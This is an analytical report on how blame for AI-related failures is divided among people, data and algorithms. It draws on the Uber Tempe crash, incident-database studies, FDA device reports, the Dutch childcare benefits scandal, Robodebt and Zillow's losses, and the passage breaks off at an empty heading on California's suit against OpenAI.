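The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing causes at Uber, which were poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, and attributed them all to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

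The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, though a reader could easily take this as a ranking of guilt with the driver first. US law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. It addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations, including Uber, Arizona and the federal road-safety regulator. In an added statement, the vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attributed complacency to Uber as well as to Vasquez. He thought the company had dropped the second employee partly because everything was going so well.

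The criminal case, by contrast, was against Vasquez and not Uber. In March 2019, a county prosecutor wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation, without explaining why (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*, the prosecutor told the court that her only job had been to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame, because such a crash was bound to happen once it put her in the car alone.

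No jury or civil court weighed Vasquez's conduct against Uber's, because Vasquez pleaded guilty and Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within days of the crash. Fortune (2018) noted that the settlement also let Uber avoid a possible precedent on liability for self-driving cars. The outcome therefore shows whom prosecutors thought they could convict, but it is weak evidence about who was most responsible.

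### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish calls someone in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. That person absorbs the blame and so protects the company and its technology. Her idea supports two objections to naming the last person involved as the cause. Doing so can be unfair, because that person may have had little real control, and it can leave the danger in place, because the next person inherits the same job.

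Both objections are partly right about the Tempe crash. Uber's software gave Vasquez no warning until a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to stop the car. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and convicting one driver does not change that. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Both measures would help protect pedestrians even if the next driver were no more conscientious.

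Vasquez's job was to watch the road continuously, not to wait for an alert, and someone watching continuously would have had time to brake. This weakens the fairness objection in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, which asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez or anyone else to respond instantly.

People with real control are still responsible for how they use it. Vasquez clearly met two of the three conditions for moral responsibility that Sterz and colleagues set out. Her brakes and steering worked, and she had a clear view of the road and knew the rules. The dispute is about the third condition, self-control. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency, which makes it sound like something that happened to her, but it also called the distraction deliberate. Anyone's attention might drift after 73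 uneventful trips, but if she was streaming a show to watch on the road, as the records suggest, that was a choice.

It seems reasonable to hold Vasquez answerable for looking away and Uber answerable for a test in which one driver's inattention could kill someone, without letting either judgement reduce the other. A driver who had watched the road and still missed Herzberg would have been a much clearer case of a moral crumple zone, as is the loan reviewer given thirty seconds and no credit record. The same reasoning applies to the managers who removed the second employee and decided how often to check the videos. Blaming Uber's "safety culture" can hide their responsibility, just as blaming the driver can hide the company's.

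### Dividing the blame

The facts of a case rarely determine how much of a failure was human, though people often want to give a figure, such as 60 per cent.

In the original loan example, the outdated debt, the software error and the reviewer's hasty approval were each necessary for the refusal. If a fault's share is the proportion of the harm that would disappear without it, each fault's share is 100 per cent. The shares add up to 300 per cent because this rule counts the same refusal once for each fault.

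The rule can also produce the opposite result. If the outdated debt and the software error had each lowered the applicant's score by 50 points instead of 25, either one alone would have put it below the bank's cutoff. Removing only one would not have prevented the refusal, so each would get a share of zero, although together they guaranteed it.

An equal split avoids both results. If the three faults of the original case are added one at a time in random order, the refusal happens only when the last one arrives. Each is equally likely to be last, so each gets a third. Game theorists call this share the Shapley value. The shares always add up to 100 per cent, but they depend on how finely the investigator divides the faults. If the refusal cost the applicant $12,000, and the credit agency, the software company and the bank agree to pay in proportion to their faults, each owes $4,000. If the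 investigator then lists the bank's quota as a fourth fault, because a reviewer with more time would have opened the file, the bank owes $6,000. The human share rises from a third to a half, although the events are the same. The bank might reply that the quota and the hasty approval were one fault, since one led to the other, and no fact settles whether to count them as one or two.

Another rule gives the largest share to whoever fell furthest short of what others could reasonably expect. In Tempe, that is Vasquez if the standard is Uber's phone policy, and Uber if the standard is based on research on how people monitor machines. A third rule gives it to whoever could have prevented the harm most easily. Vasquez could simply have put the phone away, but Uber could have protected people from every distracted driver in its fleet.

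AI failures can be similarly hard to classify. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) sort them into four levels, from technical components to governance, but say that a severe incident may span all four. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The repair is wrong, although no single component appears to have failed on its own.

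A list of necessary causes and possible remedies is more useful for preventing the next failure than percentages of blame. Parties who have to split the cost of a failure need percentages, and it is best to agree in the contract on how to set them, before anyone knows whom the rule will favour.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Reports put the death toll between 150 and 175, including at least 123 children (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*).

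No official findings are public. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. The investigation was in its final stages by June, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the results in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

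Public information about the causes comes from officials who spoke to the press. Erfan's newsletter cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Newsweek also reports that warnings were ignored. The newsletter's headline overstates this evidence, because the Pentagon has published no conclusion and the officials listed AI as only one of several causes.

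The companies involved have not accepted blame. The US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Knowing that a human made the final decision does little to identify the cause, because that person may have checked the target carefully or given the equivalent of a nine-second approval. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Nobody can calculate how long people spent on each target without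 knowing how many worked in parallel.

The allegations could all be true, and each needs to be tested separately. If the imagery predated the school and the software processed it correctly, the strike involved a data failure but no algorithm failure. Over-reliance on AI would then have contributed only if the people it replaced would have checked something else, such as a newer image or a local map, because they would have missed the school too however long they studied the old image. An investigator would also need to know who received the warnings, whether they concerned this building or the imagery in general, and whether the recipient could have stopped the strike. The investigator should be able to answer some of these questions from the target's file if it records the date of each image, what the software recommended, and who approved the strike.

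## How often human failures occur compared with data and algorithm failures

Nobody knows how often human failures occur across AI as a whole. In published counts, the share of cases attributed to people ranges from 7 per cent to about three-quarters, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers counted. Investigators often struggle to say how far people, data or software contributed to a single failure. Adding up causes across hundreds of failures is harder still, because the result also depends on which failures researchers collected and what they meant by "human".

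### Medical devices

The most direct comparison comes from medicine. US rules require manufacturers and hospitals to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. A search of the FDA's records from January 2015 to October 2021 found 266 reports about 25 devices that use machine learning. Two researchers gave each report one main cause, and a third helped settle disagreements:

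| Main cause | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data input, such as a scan that failed or came out faulty | 218 | 82% |
| Algorithm error | 25 | 9% |
| Other device problem | 5 | 2% |
| Use, such as wrong settings or use for the wrong purpose | 18 | 7% |

On these figures, data problems were 12 times as common as human ones. But in 203 of the 218 data-input reports, the machine captured no data, mostly because of mechanical faults such as a scanner's arm moving by itself or a machine overheating or failing to start. Most of these breakdowns could have happened to a machine without AI. Excluding those 203 reports leaves 63, made up of 25 algorithm errors, 18 use problems, 15 cases of faulty data and 5 others. The three kinds of failure are then roughly similar in number, and the numbers are too small to rank them with any confidence.

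Use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm (95 per cent confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Patients came to harm in 10 of the 18 reports of use problems (56 per cent), compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device problems (13 per cent). Because use problems were rare, they made up only 10 of the 43 harmful events (23 per cent).

Reporting rules may partly explain the fourfold difference. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt. A nurse who enters the wrong setting and corrects it in time has not caused a malfunction, so the mistake may never reach the FDA. If harmless mistakes go unreported more often than harmless malfunctions, mistakes will look rarer and more dangerous than they are.

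The 23 per cent figure depends heavily on one model of mammography machine, which accounted for 184 of the 266 reports (69 per cent) and 26 of the 43 harmful events. Among the other 24 devices, use problems could account for as many as 10 of the 17 harmful events (59 per cent), so the overall figure is of little use to a hospital that doesn't own that machine.

"Use" also differs from oversight. Six of the 18 use reports involved a heart monitor sold to consumers. In five, the monitor reported a normal rhythm while its owner was having a heart attack, which it was not designed to detect. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error, but the users were patients at home, who could easily misunderstand a normal reading during a heart attack. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and they have an interest in whether the fault lies with the product or the customer.

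Giving each report a single cause hides other failures. In one case, someone planning radiotherapy on a small laptop screen apparently moved the target area with an accidental click. Nobody noticed during review or approval, and the first treatment hit the wrong place. Those two safeguards had failed, but the report counts once, as a use problem. Some reports of faulty scans record that maintenance solved the problem but give no reason why the machine needed it. If someone had skipped a service, a human failure was counted as a device problem.

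More recent FDA records are larger but do not show the relative frequency of human failures. By November 2024, they listed 489 adverse events involving 36 of the 691 AI devices that the agency had cleared up to July 2023. There were 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death, but the records did not separate human, data and algorithm failures. Companies had also recalled 40 of the 691 devices a total of 113 times, and software problems accounted for 85 of those recalls. The recall figures reveal little about human failure because recalls address faulty products rather than misuse.

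### Privacy and ethics incidents

Organisations' decisions dominate in Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* They took 202 incidents from 2023 and 2024 from the AIAAIC repository, a crowdsourced collection of AI incidents and controversies, choosing mainly those that the repository labelled as privacy or ethical issues. Two researchers coded the causes. One incident could have several, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent:

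| Cause | Incidents | Share | What it mostly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 | 58% | Lack of consent or transparency (81), breaking the law (32) |
| Human | 69 | 34% | Deliberate abuse (54), distrust of AI (6), over-trust (5), malicious employees (4) |
| Technical | 25 | 12% | Errors and malfunctions (21), possible bias (7) |
| Developer | 10 | 5% | Intrusive or unethical functions |
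| Governmental | 8 | 4% | Gaps in the law (5), attempts to sway opinion (3) |
| Unknown | 15 | 7% | No information on the cause |

The "human" row is a poor measure of failed oversight because more than three-quarters of it is deliberate abuse, such as students making fake nude images of classmates. Only five incidents, about 2 per cent of the total, involved people trusting AI too much. In one, a shop accused a woman of theft because a facial recognition system had matched her to a banned shoplifter, although she showed three forms of photo identification. In another, a child protection worker used AI to draft a custody report and did not review it properly.

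If "human" means the people responsible for a system, the count should include organisational decisions and exclude abuse by outsiders. The organisational, developer, over-trust and malicious-employee cases then total between 117 and 136 incidents, or 58 to 67 per cent, depending on how far they overlap. Most of these incidents have little to do with checking outputs. For example, a company that trains a model on customers' photos without asking them has made a bad decision, even if the model works perfectly and no reviewer overlooked anything.

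The choice of incidents made this result likely. Privacy complaints are often about what a company decided to do with people's data, so a sample of them will contain many organisational causes. The sample also includes some controversies without confirmed harm. In South Korea, more than 56,000 parents opposed AI textbooks and delayed their introduction, and Hadan and colleagues counted this as an incident caused by lack of trust. When the researchers checked 20 other reports that the repository had not labelled as privacy or ethics issues, 12 fit their definitions, so the labels had missed many relevant cases. The researchers thought these cases followed similar patterns.

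Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used the same repository in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* to show that many AI products don't work. From more than 800 cases, they kept only the 283 in which the technology itself had failed. Technical failure therefore contributed to every case in their collection, compared with 12 per cent of Hadan's, and neither figure estimates how common technical failure is elsewhere. Even Raji's technical categories include human choices, such as building a system for an impossible task, leaving out a safety feature or exaggerating what the product could do.

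The detailed counts above come from the March 2025 version of Hadan's paper. A September 2025 revision kept the 202 incidents and still reported widespread harm from poor organisational decisions and legal non-compliance.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of harms and near misses based largely on press reports, covers a wider range of failures. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) classified all 874 incidents in the database as of January 2025. Two researchers could assign each incident to several categories. After two practice rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

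About half of the incidents (50.3 per cent) involved an unreliable model, such as driving software that ran a red light. Harmful or biased output appeared in 32.4 per cent, irresponsible or unintended use in 30.9 per cent, and malicious use in 27.7 per cent. Problems with the data used to adapt a model appeared in only 7.6 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some of the 874 incidents had more than one label, for a total of about 1,350 labels.

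The 30.9 per cent figure comes closest to measuring human failure, but it combines cases of people using software beyond its intended purpose, people relying on it too much, and employers automating layoffs with no human oversight. The developers surveyed for the same paper rated this category the least important of eight concerns, although it was the third most frequent in the database.

Data failures are probably undercounted because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the database records what users experience. A journalist can see that a car ran a red light but usually can't see which images were missing from its training data. Organisational failures ranked first in Hadan's table but could not have done so in this one, because none of its categories covers bad decisions by managers. The categories came from interviews with 16 people who build AI software.

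*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), by Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, links a random sample of 200 incidents from the same database to six mechanisms, with failed human oversight as a separate category. An incident could again have more than one mechanism. AI failures were by far the most common, linked to 89 incidents, so failed human oversight must have contributed to fewer than 89, or less than 45 per cent.

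One of Hoffmann's examples shows why it is sensible to allow more than one type of failure per case. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take an English test for a British visa. Over three years, the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, yet reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and called the rest questionable. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. The software was plainly faulty because it flagged nearly everyone, and the reviewers provided little check because they confirmed most of its results, so the case involved both an algorithm failure and a human one.

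The mix of incidents has also changed over time. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reported that only eight of the 92 incidents then in the database involved any malicious intent. In November 2026, MIT's incident tracker, which uses a language model to classify the same database, listed about half of incidents as intentionally caused. Its largest group involves malicious actors, mostly in fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos.

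The rise from 9 per cent to about half does not mean that developers and reviewers have become less careful, because the figures include harm caused by people who are not responsible for overseeing the system, such as a fraudster who fakes a celebrity's voice. As such cases fill the database, the share of incidents involving a missed error will fall even if reviewers miss as many errors as before. The tracker also dates only 2 per cent of incidents to before deployment, but this reflects when the harm occurred more than when someone made the decisive mistake. A bank can choose a bad threshold in April and first wrongly refuse an applicant in June.

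### Workplace incidents

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about developers in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They conclude that about 83 per cent of workplace AI incidents stem from a mismatch between the system's traits and what workers wanted, and that developers may be responsible for 74 per cent of the mismatched tasks.

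The study started with 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to November 2025. A language model identified 286 that happened at work, and 214 of these matched tasks that workers had rated. For each task, 202 workers had said which of two opposite traits they would prefer in an AI system, across 12 pairs such as "imaginative" or "practical". The language model then read the news coverage to see which traits the system had shown. When a trait differed from the one workers preferred, the model judged whether the incident would still have occurred if the system had shown the preferred trait. If not, the mismatch counted as a cause. At least one mismatch counted as a cause in 179 of the 214 incidents.

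This procedure can count an ordinary error as a mismatch. The most frequent problem, in 59 per cent of the mismatched tasks, was that the AI system was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Almost any wrong answer is imprecise, so asking whether an incident would have happened with a more precise system is close to asking whether it would have happened without the error, and the answer will nearly always be no.

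The procedure also gives each incident 12 chances to qualify, one for each pair. Suppose that each pair had only a 14 per cent chance of counting as a cause, independently of the others. The chance that none of them counted would be 0.86 to the power of 12, or about 16 per cent, so about 84 per cent of incidents would have at least one mismatch, even though no single trait mattered very often. The real pairs are neither independent nor equally common, but a total that includes every incident with at least one mismatch out of 12 will tend to be high.

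Two researchers reviewed the language model's answers for 100 incidents and largely agreed with them, but this provides limited reassurance. They saw the model's answers before judging them, which could have anchored their judgment, as happens with loan reviewers. More importantly, their agreement shows only that the model interpreted the articles much as they did. A news article may not contain the evidence to decide whether the incident would really have gone differently.

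The evidence for the developer figure is weaker. The researchers asked 197 developers with AI experience which traits they would prefer for the same tasks. If these developers preferred the trait that workers disliked, the researchers attributed the mismatch to the developers of the system in the incident. But the people surveyed had not necessarily built any of those systems, and the survey recorded their preferences rather than actual design decisions. Even the developers who built the systems may have been following orders. The percentage is also unclear, because the paper gives 74 per cent but its own counts, 293 of 378 tasks, come to 78 per cent.

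One of the incidents shows that a single label can hide other causes. A South African legal team used a research tool that invented case law, which ended up in an urgent court filing. In the researchers' terms, this was a mismatch, because the lawyers needed a practical system and got an imaginative one. It was also an algorithm failure and a human failure, because whoever filed the document had not looked up the cases the tool invented.

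De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot definitively establish causation or rule out other causes. Their surveys are still useful evidence that developers and workers want different things. People in human resources, for instance, wanted explanations where developers preferred speed. A company could prevent some incidents by asking workers what they want before it builds a system. The study does not show that this would prevent 83 per cent of incidents, or that developers caused three-quarters of the mismatches.

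### The claim that most AI failures are human

The best-known AI failures are not a representative sample of all failures, so they cannot show whether human or technical failures are more common. Popular articles often present the question as settled. *Avoiding AI Pitfalls in 2026*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditing and governance, states that "The biggest AI failures of 2025 weren't technical" and attributes them to weak controls, unclear ownership and misplaced trust. This may be a fair judgement about the best-known cases.

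According to the summary of *When Algorithms Cross the Line*, an episode of the podcast The Digital Transformation Playbook, most incidents stem from organisational decisions. The summary refers to research on 202 privacy and ethics incidents, which matches Hadan's study, where organisational causes reached 58 per cent. The claim is accurate for those incidents but misleading if applied to AI failures in general, because the sample leaves out most crashes, misdiagnoses and software faults that nobody had labelled as a privacy or ethics issue.

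The available counts disagree mainly because they answer different questions:

| Source | Cases counted | Who assigned the cause | Nearest category to human failure | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reports | 266 reports on medical devices | Researchers, mostly from manufacturers' accounts | Mistakes in use, including by patients | 7% |
| Gao and colleagues | 874 incidents of all kinds | Researchers | Irresponsible or unintended use | 31% |
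| Hoffmann | 200 incidents chosen at random | Researcher | Failed human oversight | Under 45% |
| Hadan and colleagues | 202 privacy and ethics incidents | Researchers | Organisational decisions | 58% |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | 378 mismatched workplace tasks | Language model and surveys | Developers' preferences | 74% or 78% |

The share of failures classed as human rises as the category shifts from the people using the system to those who designed it or decided to deploy it. None of these counts supports the claim that most AI failures are human if "human" means a mistake by a user or reviewer. The claim is probably true if "human" includes every decision by managers and developers, but almost any failure would then count as human.

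Failed business projects should be counted separately from incidents. If a bank abandons a loan-scoring system during testing because it costs too much, the project has failed but no applicant has lost a loan. If the system makes money while refusing creditworthy people, the bank may call the project a success, but the refusals are still incidents. Asking staff why projects failed can uncover confused goals, poor data or unrealistic deadlines, but the answers are opinions from people who may be defending their own work, such as an engineer who blames the managers. A percentage from such interviews shouldn't be added to the incident counts or used in place of them.

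### Why no general rate follows

The figures above are all shares of total incidents. Calculating how often a kind of failure occurs requires dividing the number of failures by the number of times people used the system, which is unknown for most AI.

Incident counts alone don't show which kind of failure happens more often, because the rate also depends on how many decisions the systems made. Suppose a database contains 30 incidents in which a reviewer missed an error and 60 in which software failed with no reviewer present. If the systems with reviewers made one million decisions and the others made ten million, the first group had 30 incidents per million decisions and the second had six. If the numbers of decisions were swapped, the rates would be three and 60 per million.

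Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where researchers can calculate a failure rate, because they know how far the cars have driven. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes work that uses the cars' mileage and California's records of disengagements, the moments when a car leaves autonomous mode and gives control to the driver. But researchers define failure differently, with some counting disengagements and others counting errors in the software that perceives the road. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent of mileage, so a rate per completed task makes more sense. Companies may have such figures, but Zheng and colleagues note that industrial reliability data are often proprietary and sensitive.

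The comparison also depends on what counts as one incident. Hoffmann notes that one entry in the AI Incident Database can cover many separate harms. An investigation of COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend, covered more than 18,000 people. Counting it as one incident gives it the same weight as a single car crash. If people were counted instead, it would outweigh everything else in many samples and change the apparent balance between human and algorithm failures.

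Press coverage distorts the balance further, since journalists have to find out about a failure and consider it worth reporting. If the press covered one in ten of 500 celebrity deepfakes and one in 10,000 of 100,000 wrongful loan refusals, a database built from press reports would hold 50 deepfakes and ten refusals. Five-sixths of its incidents would involve deliberate abuse, although wrongful refusals were 200 times as common. Hadan and colleagues found that companies rarely disclose incidents themselves, which makes failures inside an organisation particularly easy to miss. For example, a loan applicant usually doesn't learn that a reviewer spent only nine seconds confirming the refusal.

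Most lapses in oversight also cause no incident. Suppose reviewers confirm 10,000 recommendations without reading the files, and the software is wrong in 1 per cent of them. Only 100 of those lapses would lead to wrong decisions. An incident database could contain at most those 100, so it would miss at least 99 per cent of the lapses. It would also miss errors that people caught and corrected routinely, because nobody has to report them. Eleven of the FDA reports do describe near misses, in which users spotted a problem in time, such as an overdose of insulin or radiation.

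Those 100 wrong decisions are as hard to classify as the single refused loan, because in each one both the review and the software or its data failed. A researcher could count all or none of them as human failures, depending on whether they ask only why nobody stopped the wrong recommendation or only what produced it.

A single organisation can do better, because it knows how many decisions it made and can look for errors that nobody complained about. Suppose the bank takes a random sample of 2,000 decisions and has auditors investigate each one fully. They find 40 wrong decisions and record every failure that contributed. Outdated or missing data contributed to 18, the software's reasoning to 26, and a poor review to 30. Those are rates of 9, 13 and 15 per 1,000 decisions. They add up to more than the 20 wrong decisions per 1,000 because many of the wrong decisions had more than one cause.

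The rates would be imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for poor reviews runs from about 11 to 21 per 1,000, and a difference of 30 cases to 26 is too small for the bank to conclude that its reviewers failed more often than its software. The rates would also apply only to that bank, with its present software, staff and quota. But they would include refusals that never made the news, and the bank could give its reviewers more time, then repeat the audit to see whether the rate of poor reviews had fallen.

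## What human failures cost

An audit like this would measure how often the bank's reviewers and software fail, but not how much harm the failures do. A wrongful refusal may cost one applicant a few hundred dollars, while another may lose the house she was about to buy, and the bank may never have to cover either loss.

### Kinds of cost and who bears them

| Cost | Example at the bank | Who bears it |
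|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | A refused applicant borrows elsewhere at a higher rate | The applicant and her family |
| Compensation | The bank refunds part of her extra interest | The bank, or its supplier or insurer if a contract says so |
| Fines | A regulator penalises the bank | The bank's shareholders |
| Lost business | Customers leave, or the bank withdraws the product | Shareholders, and staff who lose their jobs |
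| Repair | Staff reopen thousands of old refusals | The bank, or taxpayers if a public body made the decisions |
| Extra review | The bank hires more reviewers | The bank, and borrowers if it raises its fees |

Adding up these costs can count the same money twice. If the applicant pays $3,000 in extra interest and the bank refunds $2,000, the total loss is still $3,000, but the bank now bears $2,000 of it. Harm that nobody claims compensation for doesn't appear in any accounts. In the FDA's reports on medical devices, mistakes in using a device involved harm more often than problems with the device did, but nobody put a price on that harm.

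Most published totals cannot be split by cause. Accounts record what an organisation spent money on, such as lawyers, refunds or new software, but not which fault led to the spending. Settlements often end a dispute before a court decides who did what. Cruise's losses, for instance, combine the costs of its failed disclosures, the accident and a business that was already losing money. Totals also depend on decisions people make after the failure, including how generously and how quickly they compensate the victims.

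### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) recounts that from 2013 to 2019 the office used a self-learning model to pick out applications that might be fraudulent, and that the model treated nationality as a risk factor. Officials checked the high-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, they were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had little information for judging whether the model was right.

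The tax office read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove she had paid €200 of her own might have to repay all of it. When officials suspected fraud at a childcare agency, they stopped payments to whole groups of its customers. They also recorded many parents as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

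A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the tax office had wrongly accused about 26,000 families and violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the following month. Frimpong also cites more than 1,600 cases in which youth-protection services removed children from affected families, though debt may not have been the reason in every case. A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024, also held parliament responsible for passing the strict law and the courts for upholding the all-or-nothing reading of it until 2019.

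Officials could have stopped earlier. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote a memo arguing that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Palmen later became the state secretary in charge of repairing the damage.

Human decisions seem to have caused most of the financial damage in the Dutch child benefit scandal, so NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) oversimplifies by attributing the scandal to an algorithm. The discrimination did come partly from the model and the people who chose its inputs. The model influenced whom officials checked, and leaving nationality out of it would have spread the checks more fairly. But some parents would still have lost a whole year's allowance over small paperwork errors. Under a proportionate rule, a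 false alarm from the same model would usually have meant an unpleasant letter and a small correction.

The cost of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal has grown for years. In 2021 the cabinet had a €5 billion compensation fund, according to NL Times' *Children hurt in tax office benefits scandal will get compensation* (2021). By the end of 2025 the repair had cost about €6.9 billion, and the government had made a total of €11.6 billion available, the finance ministry told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). In October 2026 the budget was heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. An earlier estimate went as high as €14 billion, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit scandal compensation plan will go ahead* (2024), which attributes the figure to the broadcaster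 NOS.

Just over €1.7 billion of the €6.9 billion was basic compensation to parents. The state had recognised 43,753 victims, who received an average of about €40,400 each after a full assessment. The whole bill comes to about €158,000 per victim because it also includes debts that the state took over, payments to children, further damages and the cost of running the scheme.

Some of the cost comes from failures in the process meant to repair the harm. Courts set the agency handling the claims 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it missed 14,083 of them (79 per cent). Missed deadlines can lead to penalty payments by the state. In addition, 14,805 parents were not recognised as victims at a quick first check but were accepted after a fuller assessment.

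The newspaper NRC found that the ministry had also wrongly paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite officials' warnings, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). That would come to at least €600 million. NRC relied on seven people close to the process and on internal emails and memos. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the state secretary accepted that parliament was right to ask about possible overcompensation. A flat minimum payment was a defensible way to help people quickly, but it makes the total paid a poor measure of the harm the tax office did.

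The total could still rise. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim, according to parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). The 2021 scheme had offered children between €2,000 and €10,000 each, and about 95,000 were expected to qualify. Compensation is also behind schedule. In September, one foundation was settling about 300 claims for extra damages a month but needed to settle at least 675 to finish by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

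### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused similar harm with simple automation and no machine learning. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six. The scheme averaged this income over the year's 26 fortnights, so they appeared to have earned A$1,000 in each, even while they had no job. The benefits agency then told them to prove they did not owe the money.

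Robodebt failed because people chose the wrong data, averaging annual totals for a test that needed fortnightly figures. The software did what its designers intended. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this averaging did not fit the law, but the scheme went ahead in 2015. The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts.

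The money is easier to trace to human decisions than in the Dutch case because the method itself was unlawful. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had collected about A$751 million of the A$1.76 billion it wrongly demanded. It had to return that money. It also agreed to settlements of A$112 million in 2020 and another A$475 million in 2025. The settlements' total of A$587 million is closer to the cost of the harm than the much larger total of the debts, but the settlements were negotiated and may be well below what people lost.

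### Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow, an American property website, used software to forecast the resale prices of homes, which it bought, lightly repaired and resold. In November 2021 it announced it would close this business and cut about a quarter of its staff, after writing down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter. The home-buying segment lost $881 million that year.

Zillow's loss depended on how many homes its managers chose to buy as well as on its price forecasts. The forecasts were wrong, and Zillow paid more for many homes than it later expected to sell them for. But managers also decided how much money to risk on those forecasts, and Zillow's purchases rose from 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021 to 9,680 in the third. If it had overpaid by $30,000 on each, an invented but plausible figure, it would have lost $114 million on the second quarter's purchases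 and $290 million on the third's. People usually call this an algorithm failure, and Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, encouraged that reading by blaming the unpredictability of house prices.

The Wall Street Journal reported that month that managers trying to catch up with a rival, Opendoor, had discouraged pricing staff from questioning the software's offers. If so, Zillow weakened human review of the offers just as it was putting more money at risk. It had also bought homes faster than it could renovate them, so it had to hold them longer and rely on forecasts further into the future.

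Opendoor bought even more homes in the same quarter and made a gross profit on its sales, so the difficult market doesn't fully explain Zillow's loss. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022 after the market turned, which suggests that the business was risky even with better forecasts or timing. Management decisions probably explain much of Zillow's loss, but no published figure separates their effect from that of the forecasting errors. Shareholders lost money and some staff lost their jobs, while some home sellers gained because Zillow overpaid them.

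### California's suit against OpenAI

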